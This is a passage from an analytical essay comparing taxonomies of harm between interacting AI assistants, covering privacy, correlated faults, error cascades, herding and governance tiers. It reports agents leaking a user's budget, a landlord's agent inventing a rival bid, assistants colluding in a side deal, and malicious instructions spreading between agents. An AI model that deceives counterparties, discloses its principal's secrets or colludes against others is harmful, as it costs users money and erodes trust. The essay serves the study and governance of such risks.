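The weighted lottery removes the conflict completely because nobody wastes money, yet the richer applicant is still three times as likely to get the flat. Most people would consider the even lottery the fair one, but the richer applicant would prefer the race. The definition of conflict covers the waste in a race but not the richer applicant's advantage. If the faster assistant costs nothing extra to run, the race wastes nothing either, so there is no failure. Leaving out constant-sum settings is therefore a minor problem by itself, and the remaining problem is the one Robert had with the sushi.

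### Secrets that change hands

Assistants can also do harm in a negotiation that is efficient and fair. For example, an assistant might find a restaurant that pleases both diners but reveal during the negotiation that its user's partner has a clinic appointment.

To explain what went wrong, the ethics report's privacy chapter contrasts contextual integrity with an older idea, in which information is either private or public and people should control what is private. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a "right to be let alone" along these lines in 1890, in response to newspaper gossip. This idea is hard to apply to cameras in public streets, where people are in plain view but may still object to surveillance. Contextual integrity avoids the problem because whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of its setting, not on whether the information is private or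 public.

For example, a tenant's assistant might tell a landlord's assistant the tenant's salary so that the landlord can check that the rent is affordable, as most people would expect. If the landlord's assistant then passes the tenant's salary to a car dealer's sales agent, the tenant can reasonably object, because the same information has gone to a different recipient in a different setting. The rent is the same in both cases, so comparing the outcomes of the rental negotiation would not reveal the breach, which happened in a message.

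Contextual integrity also protects people who have no part in the negotiation. A user can agree to let an assistant share personal details, but the partner with the clinic appointment never agreed. A test that checks only whether the user consented would miss the harm to the partner.

Zhu and colleagues observed something similar with a user's own secret. They instructed the buyer's agent not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but many agents revealed it when the seller's agent asked early in the conversation. The seller's agent then based its offers on that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. A buyer with a budget of £1,200 might pay £1,100 for a laptop listed at £1,000. The DeepSeek models and the newest OpenAI models in the study didn't overpay in this way, but the other four did to some degree. The researchers traced the overpayment to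 disclosure by reading a sample of the conversations, so we don't know exactly how often disclosure led to overpayment.

Keeping the budget secret wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price within their limit. Their average discount was nearly nine points smaller than that of agents with tight budgets. The user could give the assistant a figure below the true limit, but might lose some worthwhile deals.

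The overpayment for the laptop moves £100 from buyer to seller, so it isn't a conflict. Unlike the clinic appointment, though, it fits under multi-agent security, because the seller's agent extracted the buyer's budget and used it.

Hammond and colleagues' "compounding of privacy loss" doesn't fit the appointment either, because the assistant that mentioned the clinic caused the whole loss in one sentence. But disclosures to many companies can add up to a large loss even if each disclosure respects the norms. To prevent both harms, a regulator would need rules for each message and a limit on the total.

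Writing those rules is hard because people disagree about the norms. The privacy chapter describes an assistant that shares a person's name and contact details with the emergency services on request. Many people wouldn't object, but someone from a community with bad experiences of the authorities might. Within a family, whether the assistant should share information may depend on whether there is a history of abuse. A single line in the instructions, such as the one about budgets, can't cover such cases, and an experimenter testing them would need to ask the people the information is about.

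### Implications as categories

A classification should help people look for harms, count them and decide who is responsible. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues lists inequality and privacy as ethical implications, but listing them there does little of this. The report gives a definition, typical instances and research directions for each failure and risk factor, but only a single paragraph for each implication. The table that labels its 13 case studies has columns for the failures and risk factors but none for the implications. If someone added Anthropic's mixed markets to that table, it would have no column for the money that Haiku users lost.

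A good argument for this arrangement is that the scheme sorts failures by the agents' incentives and the mechanisms behind them, so effects on people belong elsewhere. "Unfairness" would be an odd fourth entry after miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Diffused accountability, another of the implications, supports this argument because it makes any harm harder to remedy and isn't a separate kind of harm.

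The argument is weaker for inequality and privacy, because people can suffer those harms when nothing else has gone wrong. The definition of conflict also depends on whether an outcome is on the Pareto frontier, not just on incentives, so it already involves judging how well people have done. Hammond and colleagues judged outcomes by efficiency and could also have judged them by fairness.

Efficiency is easier to apply than fairness, which needs a principle that people can agree on, because efficiency never requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether we should tolerate inequality between agents, as societies tolerate inequality between lawyers, or judge it more strictly because a rich user can run so many agents at once.

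Lewis Hammond and Iason Gabriel, who worked on the two main taxonomies, also co-wrote *Agentic Inequality*, which divides inequality in access to AI agents into whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Running more agents can partly make up for lower quality, since several ordinary agents may outperform one better agent if they differ enough from each other, while near-identical copies add little. To measure the inequality, *Agentic Inequality* suggests comparing free and paid agents on the same tasks, tracking their use by income, and recording what happens when agents of different strength face each other. Anthropic's mixed markets come close to the third measurement, because each participant had one agent in each run and only its quality differed.

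## Do user-centred taxonomies hide what happens at the level of the system?

When a weak assistant overpays by $2.45, one can identify the person who lost the money. Other harms are visible only when one looks at many assistants together. One objection to user-centred taxonomies is that they have no place for such harms if every entry describes what one assistant might do to one user. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

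Suppose 10,000 people let assistants pay their bills, and each assistant has a 0.1% chance per day of wrongly cancelling a payment. If the faults are independent, about ten users lose a payment each day. The standard deviation of this daily number is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3, so a day with more than 20 cancellations is rare. If all the assistants instead share one fault with the same daily probability, nobody loses a payment on most days, but on average one day in a thousand, all 10,000 users do.

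Each user's risk is 0.1% a day in both cases, so a list of what can happen to a user would have the same entry for both. But suppose the bank can restore 50 payments a day. It can fix independent faults on the day they happen, but it needs 200 days to clear the shared fault, and the average affected user waits more than three months. The entry is therefore incomplete even as a description of one user's risk, because the harm from a cancelled payment depends on how many other people need help at the same time.

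A test can also miss the difference. If testers watched all 10,000 assistants for a day, they would find about ten independent faults. With the shared fault, they would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, so the more dangerous population would usually look perfect. They would need to watch for about eight years for a 95% chance of seeing the shared fault once. Finding out which assistants run on the same software would be quicker.

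A single assistant could cancel a payment, but it couldn't cause the queue at the bank. One could argue that this still isn't a harm between assistants, because the assistants in this example never deal with each other, but Hammond and colleagues include such correlated failures under network effects.

### Faults that assistants share

Most real faults will be neither fully independent nor fully shared. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors (the square of their standard deviation), and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors. With *N* agents, the variance of the average error is

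(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't. In the payment example, σ² is about 0.001, and a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 cancellations a day to about 32. With a million users and the same correlation, the standard deviation would still be about 0.3% of all users, three times the average share who lose a payment. If the faults were independent, it would be about 0.003%.

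Ross and colleagues divide the shared part of the errors into what comes from agents belonging to the same model family and what comes from their facing the same surroundings. For example, a faulty update affects only one company's assistants, while a redesigned bank website might confuse every company's. If two companies each served half of the 10,000 users, a faulty update would usually affect 5,000 people instead of 10,000, but the new website could still affect them all.

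Hammond and colleagues suggest using more diverse models to reduce correlated failures, but Ross and colleagues doubt that more providers would solve the problem. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts, which can include sensible reactions as well as errors, were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent.

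Their simulated market shows that similar behaviour can also be useful. As language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then added commentary in every round that claimed the agents' estimate of the value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as when all of them traded at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model.

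The comparison shows what can happen when many agents trust the same bad source. For instance, if every tenant's assistant used a rent index that was 10% too high, tenants across a city might overpay, whichever companies made their assistants. The comparison doesn't show that language models are more gullible than people, because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate and the random traders ignored it by design.

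### Errors that spread

Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues showed this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as humorously or for teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

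That means each rewrite lost, on average, about 6% of the remaining correct answers. An editor who compared each version only with the one before might have approved every step. The models are old, though, and newer ones might preserve more. The same model did all the rewriting, so a single assistant that kept summarising its own notes could lose facts in the same way. Having more assistants does make long chains more likely.

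In teams of agents, one error can spread to every member. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six software frameworks for such teams by planting an error in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with agents assigned to review the work. One reason is repeated exposure. Suppose each agent that repeats a false claim has a 20% chance of convincing another agent. Five agents repeating it then have a 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%, chance of convincing that agent, even if all five got the claim from the same source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other.

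*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to where the fault began. The median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was five recorded steps. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained unused evidence against the error. Since the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents catch an error in time.

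The agents in such teams work on a common task and have good reason to trust each other, while assistants with different users have less reason to. If a tenant's assistant claims that a similar flat nearby costs only £800, the landlord's assistant will probably check the claim. But neither side gains from lying about when a restaurant closes, so a mistake about the closing time could spread more easily.

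Testing agents individually can still reveal much about how errors spread. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a model that combines each agent's measured response to errors with the structure of the team. In experiments, the model could predict how strongly errors spread in some systems relative to others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that more reliable agents start fewer cascades. The objection to looking at one assistant at a time is therefore weaker if testers deliberately feed it other agents' mistakes. Testers also need to know which agents will talk to each other, which is harder to predict for strangers' assistants than for a company's own team of agents.

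### The 2010 flash crash

Both main reports use the 2010 flash crash to show what interacting programs can do, but they disagree about how much of it the programs caused. US stock indices began to fall rapidly at 2.32pm on 6 May 2010. By 2.47pm they had lost about a trillion dollars of market value, and twenty minutes later they had regained most of it. Hughes and colleagues call this a runaway process caused by interacting algorithms, and say many experts consider automated trading "the smoking gun".

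Hammond and colleagues are more cautious. They write that, according to more recent studies, high-frequency trading algorithms didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. They cite a 2017 study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which Ross and colleagues also cite when they describe the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules catastrophically synchronising.

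Part of the disagreement may be about the word "cause". Suppose a large sale lowers a price by 1%, and programs react to each fall by selling enough to cause another nine-tenths as large. The falls add up to 1%/(1 − 0.9), or 10%. The programs didn't start the fall, but without their reactions it would have been a tenth as large. If each reaction were half as large as the fall before it, the total would be 2%. Hammond and colleagues' more cautious account is enough to support the concern about feedback loops, but it is weaker evidence that programs will start a crash by themselves.

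The two reports largely agree on the remedy. Hughes and colleagues say the selling stopped only when an automatic mechanism paused the market, and Hammond and colleagues also recommend pauses when a system's behaviour crosses certain thresholds. They suggest introducing model updates gradually and, for the most important systems, possibly controlling whether updates happen at the same time. The payment example shows why gradual updates could help. If a company tried a faulty update on 100 users first and the fault appeared on the first day, 100 people would lose a payment instead of 10,000.

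### Experiments with large populations

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow a crowd of other language models. They used 168,480 agents in 13 populations, each running on a single model. Every agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of agents chose without seeing the others' recommendations. Another 16 groups saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and eight of these groups also saw the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

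The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of these recommendations differed from that of the independent ones. When agents could see the counts, their recommendations diverged about nine times as much as people's had in an earlier experiment with real songs, and about four times as much when the list was also sorted by popularity. With the sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

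People's choices moved back towards the songs with the most independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, while the agents showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics. Still, if assistants choose restaurants from a list that shows the number of bookings, a few early diners might determine which restaurant is full for months. Every diner might get a decent meal, so a list of harms to users would show nothing wrong, but a better restaurant would lose business because it happened to get fewer bookings in its first week.

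In Hashemi and colleagues' study, agents could see what the others had chosen, and more capable models followed the crowd less. Ross and colleagues found that capable models behave more alike, although the models in their 64 scenarios responded separately. These findings are compatible because an assistant that doesn't copy the others can still make the same choice if they reason the same way.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* offers weak evidence of this. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller models 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to use it, three or four would have done so only 31% of the time (5/16). However, the study had only 43 runs, which varied several factors at once.

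Some problems appear only in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. Large groups also tended to reach poor outcomes when agents imitated whichever strategies had performed best. The agents had fixed strategies and were anonymous, so they couldn't build reputations, which might have helped. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on small tests. In the example of the town with 100 restaurant tables, too, the harm began only when a thirteenth assistant held five tables.

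*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which individually unbiased agents developed a strong shared bias as they interacted. Testing each agent beforehand would not have revealed this bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) raises the question of whether there is a size beyond which adding agents no longer changes how the population behaves. If there is, testers could simulate a population of that size instead of millions of assistants.

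### From reports to lists and benchmarks

The objection is mostly unfair to the full 2024 ethics report. Its cooperation chapter covers runaway processes as one of five areas, and Hughes and colleagues want researchers to spot feedback loops early and learn which kinds of assistant amplify them. The report also calls for continuous monitoring of society as a whole and research on how assistants with different users affect one another.

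The cooperation chapter's five areas still don't cover shared faults, which can harm 10,000 people without any feedback loop or dealings between assistants. This may be because Hughes and colleagues expect a market with many providers and many versions of assistants. Hammond and colleagues, who expect a few similar models behind many agents, are more concerned about shared faults.

Reports lose more detail when people condense them into lists. In the ethics report's closing list, feedback loops appear only as a mechanism under coordination problems, and the MIT repository's one-line version omits them. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, could measure what the lists leave out.

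*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* sorts 40 benchmarks into ten categories of risk. Nine of the benchmarks focus on multi-agent risks, more than on any other category. But all nine use isolated test environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, so an agent could do well by refusing to do anything useful. None tests failures that cascade from one agent to another, or coordination problems that emerge over a long time in real use.

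Most of the nine are about attacks, collusion or leaks. PsySafe, for example, gives some agents "dark" personality traits and measures whether dangerous behaviour spreads to the rest of the group. AgentLeak tracks private information through agents' messages, shared memory and use of tools. An audit of only the agents' final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations AgentLeak found. That supports part of the objection, since the user sees the output but not the messages between agents.

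Ordinary mistakes receive less attention. The analysis has a separate category for robustness, which includes errors that cascade through an agent's plan, but no benchmark focuses mainly on this category. The count of nine multi-agent benchmarks could therefore give the false impression that one of them would detect a wrong closing time spreading from assistant to assistant. The search for benchmarks ended in March 2026, and *From Local Errors to System Failures* has since provided a way to measure how errors spread.

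A user-centred starting point doesn't explain this gap, because the analysis treats hazards that emerge from interaction as a separate category and cites Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, yet the benchmarks in that category still leave out cascades. A more likely reason is that testing and scoring one system at a time is easier. The payment assistant would average 99.9% whether its faults were independent or shared, because correlation between faults isn't a property of any one assistant. Ross and colleagues therefore propose audits of whole populations alongside tests of individual models.

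### Who is hurt and who is responsible

A system-level description can also hide harm to individuals. Suppose the payment assistants work perfectly for 9,900 users but misread the website of a small bank with 100 customers, each of whom has a 10% chance per day of losing a payment. The total is again about ten cancellations a day, with a standard deviation of 3. A regulator who looked only at the daily totals couldn't distinguish this from the case where all 10,000 users share the risk equally. The regulator would have to check which users lost payments to discover that they were all customers of the small bank, each losing one every ten days on average.

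Ross and colleagues' model has the same weakness when they apply it to medical billing. In this hypothetical case, hospitals' AI systems try to get as much money as possible from insurers, and insurers' systems try to pay as little as possible. The model represents the state of the whole system as a single quantity, "aggregate billing intensity", and compares it with an appropriate level. Suppose a hospital's system charges $5,000 too much for one patient, and an insurer's system wrongly refuses to pay $5,000 for another. The total is right, but the second patient may have to pay the $5,000. Neither patient appears in the model, because only the hospitals and insurers have agents.

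Terms like "cascade" and "feedback loop" can make it harder to see who could have prevented a harm. When one company's faulty update cancels 10,000 payments, that company is responsible for all of them, and the victims can make a joint complaint. Responsibility is much harder to assign when a news article loses a few facts in each of eight rewrites by different companies' agents, none of which makes a serious mistake. Hammond and colleagues add that there is little case law on what users and developers should reasonably expect from an AI agent.

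*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows that a fault can be traced through a group of agents. In one system, 20% of the failures began when the managing agent gave the group the wrong task. In 26 of the 95 failed runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed, so looking for a single cause would have been a mistake. But the researchers had records of how each run unfolded. If a wrong closing time passes through five strangers' assistants, each company may have only its own part of the record, and combining the parts could expose the users' private conversations.

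Hammond and colleagues suggest identifiers for agents, logs that reveal tampering, and technology that protects privacy during monitoring. They expect companies to build some of the necessary infrastructure themselves, such as communication protocols that make their agents more useful. Companies have less reason to pay for tools that report incidents, so Hammond and colleagues think governments may have to support those tools.

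## Can one classification record both kinds of harm?

Suppose a government has to design a form for reporting harms between assistants. A form based on the 2024 ethics report could ask who lost what, and one based on the scheme by Hammond and colleagues could ask what the agents wanted and which mechanism was involved. The form should also ask who could prevent a repeat, but neither taxonomy sorts harms by who could prevent them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, comes much closer because it sorts agents by who governs them.

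### Sorting by who governs the agents

The Australian framework has three tiers, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment whose rules bind them all. The organisations may negotiate these rules or accept a platform's. In open environments, agents interact with strangers' agents and no central authority governs them, although some participants may voluntarily adopt common standards.

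An organisation's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, not on how capable they are, and the tier can change without the organisation noticing. For example, a company might build a customer-service agent for human customers and assume that the company controls every agent involved. Once a customer sends an AI assistant instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't control, and failures from the upper tiers become possible.

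Under singular governance, agents can misunderstand each other or pass on errors and secrets. Federated governance adds failures that arise because organisations want different things or because their agents all act on the same market or resource. For each failure, the framework lists possible remedies and who could carry them out. The table shows some examples.

| Failure under federated governance | What an organisation can do with its own agents | What the shared rules can do | What the shared infrastructure can do |
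|---|---|---|---|
| Misread messages | Use fixed forms, ask for clarification | Define key terms | Enforce message formats |
| Malicious instructions that spread | Filter inputs, limit permissions | Require joint security tests | Trace where instructions came from |
| Deceptive bargaining | Require human approval of large deals | Set standards of conduct and cancellation periods | Track reputations, verify claims |
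| Overuse of a shared resource | None listed | Limit usage | Set quotas or prices |
| Collusion | Monitor its agents' messages and reasoning | Make that monitoring compulsory | Watch for matching price changes |
| Many agents reacting at once | None listed | None listed | Delay transactions, pause the market |
| Agents drawn outside the shared environment | Restrict which services they can contact | None listed | None listed |

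The gaps in the table show where an organisation can't solve a problem alone. If it tells its agents to use less of a shared resource, other organisations' agents can take what they leave. Similarly, thousands of consumers' assistants might switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price to cope with the demand. The assistants all move to the next supplier, and the cycle repeats. No single household could stop this by telling its assistant to wait. Collusion is different because an organisation could often detect it but has little reason to, since it profits while consumers pay.

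In open environments, an agent may be unable to tell whether a stranger's agent has misunderstood it or is attacking it. One party can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A faulty or malicious tool in a public directory can affect agents whose owners have never dealt with each other. Some agents might also gain so much influence over a reputation system or marketplace that it keeps favouring them. The framework also counts emergent agency as a failure at this tier. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through shared tools, but nobody has observed agents taking over their own infrastructure on a large scale.

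An organisation in an open environment can restrict its own agents and treat every stranger's agent as potentially hostile. Most other remedies need public infrastructure that no single organisation can provide. For example, technical standards for agents' identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities.

The framework lists failures of governance separately from failures in dealings between agents. In one of its examples, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so it misses the change and agrees to a price above $10,000. A manager could cancel the order if it were within one company, but this seller can insist on the deal, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

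*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it doesn't directly analyse interactions between consumers' own agents. It therefore applies when Rita's assistant books a table through a restaurant's agent, but not when her assistant and Robert's decide where to eat. Many of its remedies would be hard to transfer to the second case, because two friends have no contract that defines fair bargaining and no staff to test their assistants together. Treating the other assistant as hostile could even cause the failure the friends want to avoid, because assistants that hide their users' preferences are more likely to choose different restaurants.

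The companies that provide the assistants are in a better position to act. If one company runs both Rita's and Robert's assistants, it has the same control over them as an organisation has over its own agents under singular governance. But the two users still want different food, and the framework introduces failures from diverging interests only at the federated tier. An incident form should therefore record separately who governs the agents and whether their principals agree.

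### Sorting by scale and by remedy

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by the scale at which they arise. Micro-level risks, such as leaks of private data, arise in direct exchanges between a few agents, typically two to five. Meso-level risks arise among dozens to hundreds of agents, which may, for example, converge too early on the same wrong answer. Macro-level risks concern the behaviour of a whole system and include miscoordination, escalating conflict and collusion. The researchers call this taxonomy conceptual and preliminary, and plan to test it in experiments.

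Bisconti and colleagues also describe observable signs of each risk. For instance, if a group's answers become less varied and more confident without better evidence, the agents may have reached a false consensus. An engineer can look for such signs without guessing what the agents want, whereas the three-part scheme requires that guess. The signs can mislead, though. Strongly correlated outputs are listed as a sign of collusion, but two assistants that run on the same model may give similar answers without cooperating.

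The levels fit harms between assistants poorly. Collusion and miscoordination are on the macro-level list, but they can involve as few agents as a micro-level risk. Two pricing agents kept prices high in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, and two assistants can spoil Rita and Robert's dinner. The levels also depend on how densely the agents are connected, how hard their reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals have diverged. But Bisconti and colleagues say that at the macro level, correcting individual agents no longer restores the system, whereas telling Rita's assistant to give way would save the dinner.

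Governments have begun to recognise multi-agent risk as a subject of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI backed by more than 30 countries, covers agents in much more depth than the first edition did, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The 2026 report finds that agents' failures are distinctive because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks. These findings are a reason to collect incident reports, which would need finer categories than "interactions between agents".

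The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the three-part scheme, has since helped produce a list of remedies. In early 2026, it and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop in Paris for 40 experts. The foundation's *New Memo*, published that September, announces the resulting memo and its five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating how they interact, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents before they spread, and creating incentives through tools such as liability and insurance. The foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* describes a follow-up seminar on which actors are best placed to carry out each action.

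These five areas work better as a list of jobs than as a list of harms. The same harm might call for all five, and a person filling in a report couldn't use any of them to work out what to write down. The memo also discusses the need for shared terminology. Without it, two organisations could describe the same incident in ways nobody can compare.

### Two bidders for one flat

A combined record could have six fields: the principals, the relation between their interests, whether cooperation is wanted, who loses, the mechanism, and who can act.

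Suppose Nadia and Tom want the same flat, in a city where landlords may accept bids above the advertised rent. The landlord would accept £900 a month. The flat is worth £1,200 a month to Nadia and £1,100 to Tom. Each has an assistant that bids through the landlord's agent, which a letting company runs. If everyone bids honestly, Tom's assistant drops out at £1,100 and Nadia rents the flat for about that much.

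This could go wrong in at least two ways. The landlord's agent might ask Nadia's assistant for her budget, learn that it is £1,200, and invent a rival bid of £1,180. Her assistant then offers £1,190. Or the tenants' assistants might agree that Tom's assistant will not bid and that Nadia will pay Tom £80 a month. She then rents the flat for £900.

| Monthly gain compared with no deal | Honest bidding | Invented bid | Side deal |
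|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | £100 | £10 | £220 |
| Tom | £0 | £0 | £80 |
| Landlord | £200 | £290 | £0 |

Nadia gets the flat in all three cases, and the gains always add up to £300. Nothing is wasted, so all three outcomes are on the Pareto frontier. But the records for the two harms are very different.

| Field | Invented bid | Side deal |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Nadia, Tom and the landlord | Nadia, Tom and the landlord |
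| Relation between their interests | Mixed: Nadia and the landlord both want a deal but disagree about the rent | Mixed: Nadia and Tom compete for the flat but can both gain from a low rent |
| Is cooperation wanted? | Yes, between Nadia's assistant and the landlord's agent | No, because the landlord relies on the tenants to compete |
| Who loses | Nadia, by £90 a month | The landlord, by £200 a month |
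| Mechanism | The landlord's agent learns Nadia's limit, and her assistant can't check the rival bid | The tenants' assistants make a deal that the landlord's agent can't see |
| Who can act | The letting company and the provider of Nadia's assistant | The letting company and the providers of both tenants' assistants |

Under the three-part scheme, the side deal is collusion, but the invented bid doesn't count as any of the three failures because it only moves £90 from Nadia to the landlord. A count of failures would therefore include the landlord's loss and omit Nadia's. The scheme's risk factors would cover how both harms happened, but its labels would not record who lost or who could act.

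The ethics report is better at recording Nadia's loss. Its privacy chapter covers the disclosure of her budget, and its test for misalignment covers whether the landlord's agent favours its user too much at others' expense. But it has no entry for how the principals' interests relate or for whether their agents should cooperate. Without these, the side deal looks like two assistants serving their users well, and the landlord counts only as a member of society who ended up with less.

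In the Australian framework, the invented bid is deceptive bargaining, and the framework identifies people who could carry out the remedies. For example, the letting company could require its agent to prove that a rival bid exists without revealing who made it. Nadia's assistant could likewise prove that she can afford £1,100 without disclosing her limit. The tier would depend on how the assistants made contact. If both tenants had agreed to the letting company's terms, the case would fall under federated governance, but if their assistants had only sent emails, it would probably belong in an open environment. The framework has no separate entry for who loses, and it covers the side deal only in part because the tenants' assistants make it between themselves.

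Sorting by scale would be the least informative way to classify this case. Three agents are typical of the micro level, where the disclosure of Nadia's budget would count as "data leakage", but the side deal would count as macro-level collusion. Neither entry would record whose money changed hands or who could have stopped it.

The principals' field can reveal a harm by itself. If the landlord's cousin sent five assistants to bid against Nadia, she would seem to have five rivals, but all five bids would come from one person. The field is hard to fill in, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents with more than 1.5 million accounts, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals.

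### Would two people fill in the same record?

Each extra field gives people another chance to disagree. If two people agree on each of six fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records only 53% of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>). If they agree on each field 80% of the time, that falls to 26%. Real disagreements probably cluster. Someone who overlooks the side deal, for example, will also get the loser, the mechanism and the remedy wrong. Identical records would then be more common than these figures suggest, but the records that differed would differ in several fields at once.

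A single label can hide disagreement. Two people might both write "conflict" because one thinks the assistants wasted money and the other thinks they behaved aggressively. Separate fields would at least show where they disagree.

High agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a field works, either. Assistants' users nearly always have mixed motives, so most records will have the same entry for how their interests relate. If two people each wrote "mixed" in a random 90% of records and the same alternative in the rest, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading any cases. A useful measure of agreement has to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

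Researchers already use "miscoordination" to mean different things. Hammond and colleagues use it for failures among agents with the same objective. Bisconti and colleagues use it for agents that each pursue their own measure of success and together cause harm, as in a tragedy of the commons. Hammond and colleagues would call that conflict. In the Australian framework, overuse of a shared resource is a strategic failure, and "miscoordination" refers mainly to misunderstandings.

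Such differences can also change what a statistic seems to mean. *Institutional AI* describes a collection by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 annotated records from multi-agent systems, with 14 types of failure in three groups, one of which is "inter-agent misalignment". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the same researchers for the finding that roughly a third of failures were "inter-agent miscoordination", which seems to be the same group under another name. That group includes cases where an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, so a reader who applied Hammond and colleagues' definition of miscoordination to this figure could easily misunderstand it.

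These differences are between researchers who chose their own definitions, so they don't show how consistently people would apply one agreed set. A direct test would give several people the same incidents and written instructions, then compare their answers field by field. The instructions would need worked examples as well as definitions. The Australian framework illustrates why with an order for coffee that lists a quantity of 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. Both agents use the same form, but the buyer's agent expects 18 bags on 7 March while the supplier's agent plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July, and neither detects a problem.

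Counts are still meaningful when labels overlap, as long as whoever publishes them says whether the percentages are of incidents or of labels. The invented bid has two mechanisms, since the landlord's agent both extracted a secret and lied. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents have two mechanisms and 60 have one, which makes 140 labels. If 42 incidents involve deception, it accounts for 42% of incidents but 30% of labels, and both figures are correct.

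Deciding what counts as one incident is harder. If the letting company's agent invents bids for 1,000 flats, an engineer may count one incident because one agent was faulty, while a consumer group may count 1,000 because each tenant overpaid. The record could serve both if it linked incidents with a common cause, but someone would have to discover that cause first.

Records from different schemes can also conflict when they are merged. Hammond and colleagues class destabilising dynamics as a risk factor, but the Australian framework lists them as a failure. A database that combined the two without translating their categories could list the 2010 flash crash as a failure in one entry and as an event without a failure in another.

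The most serious difficulty may be that nobody has enough information to complete the record. Nadia doesn't know that the rival bid was invented. The letting company can check which bids were real. But calculating Nadia's loss also requires knowing that Tom would have stopped at £1,100, and only his assistant has that information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this kind of gap between organisations' records a broken attribution chain.

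It also warns that data on agents' failures are scarce, because public databases mostly contain harms that have already become public, and companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest. In the flat example, the letting company would have good reason to report a side deal that cost its client £200 a month, but little reason to report its own agent's lie. A database that relied on such reports could show tenants' assistants colluding against landlords but not landlords' agents cheating tenants.
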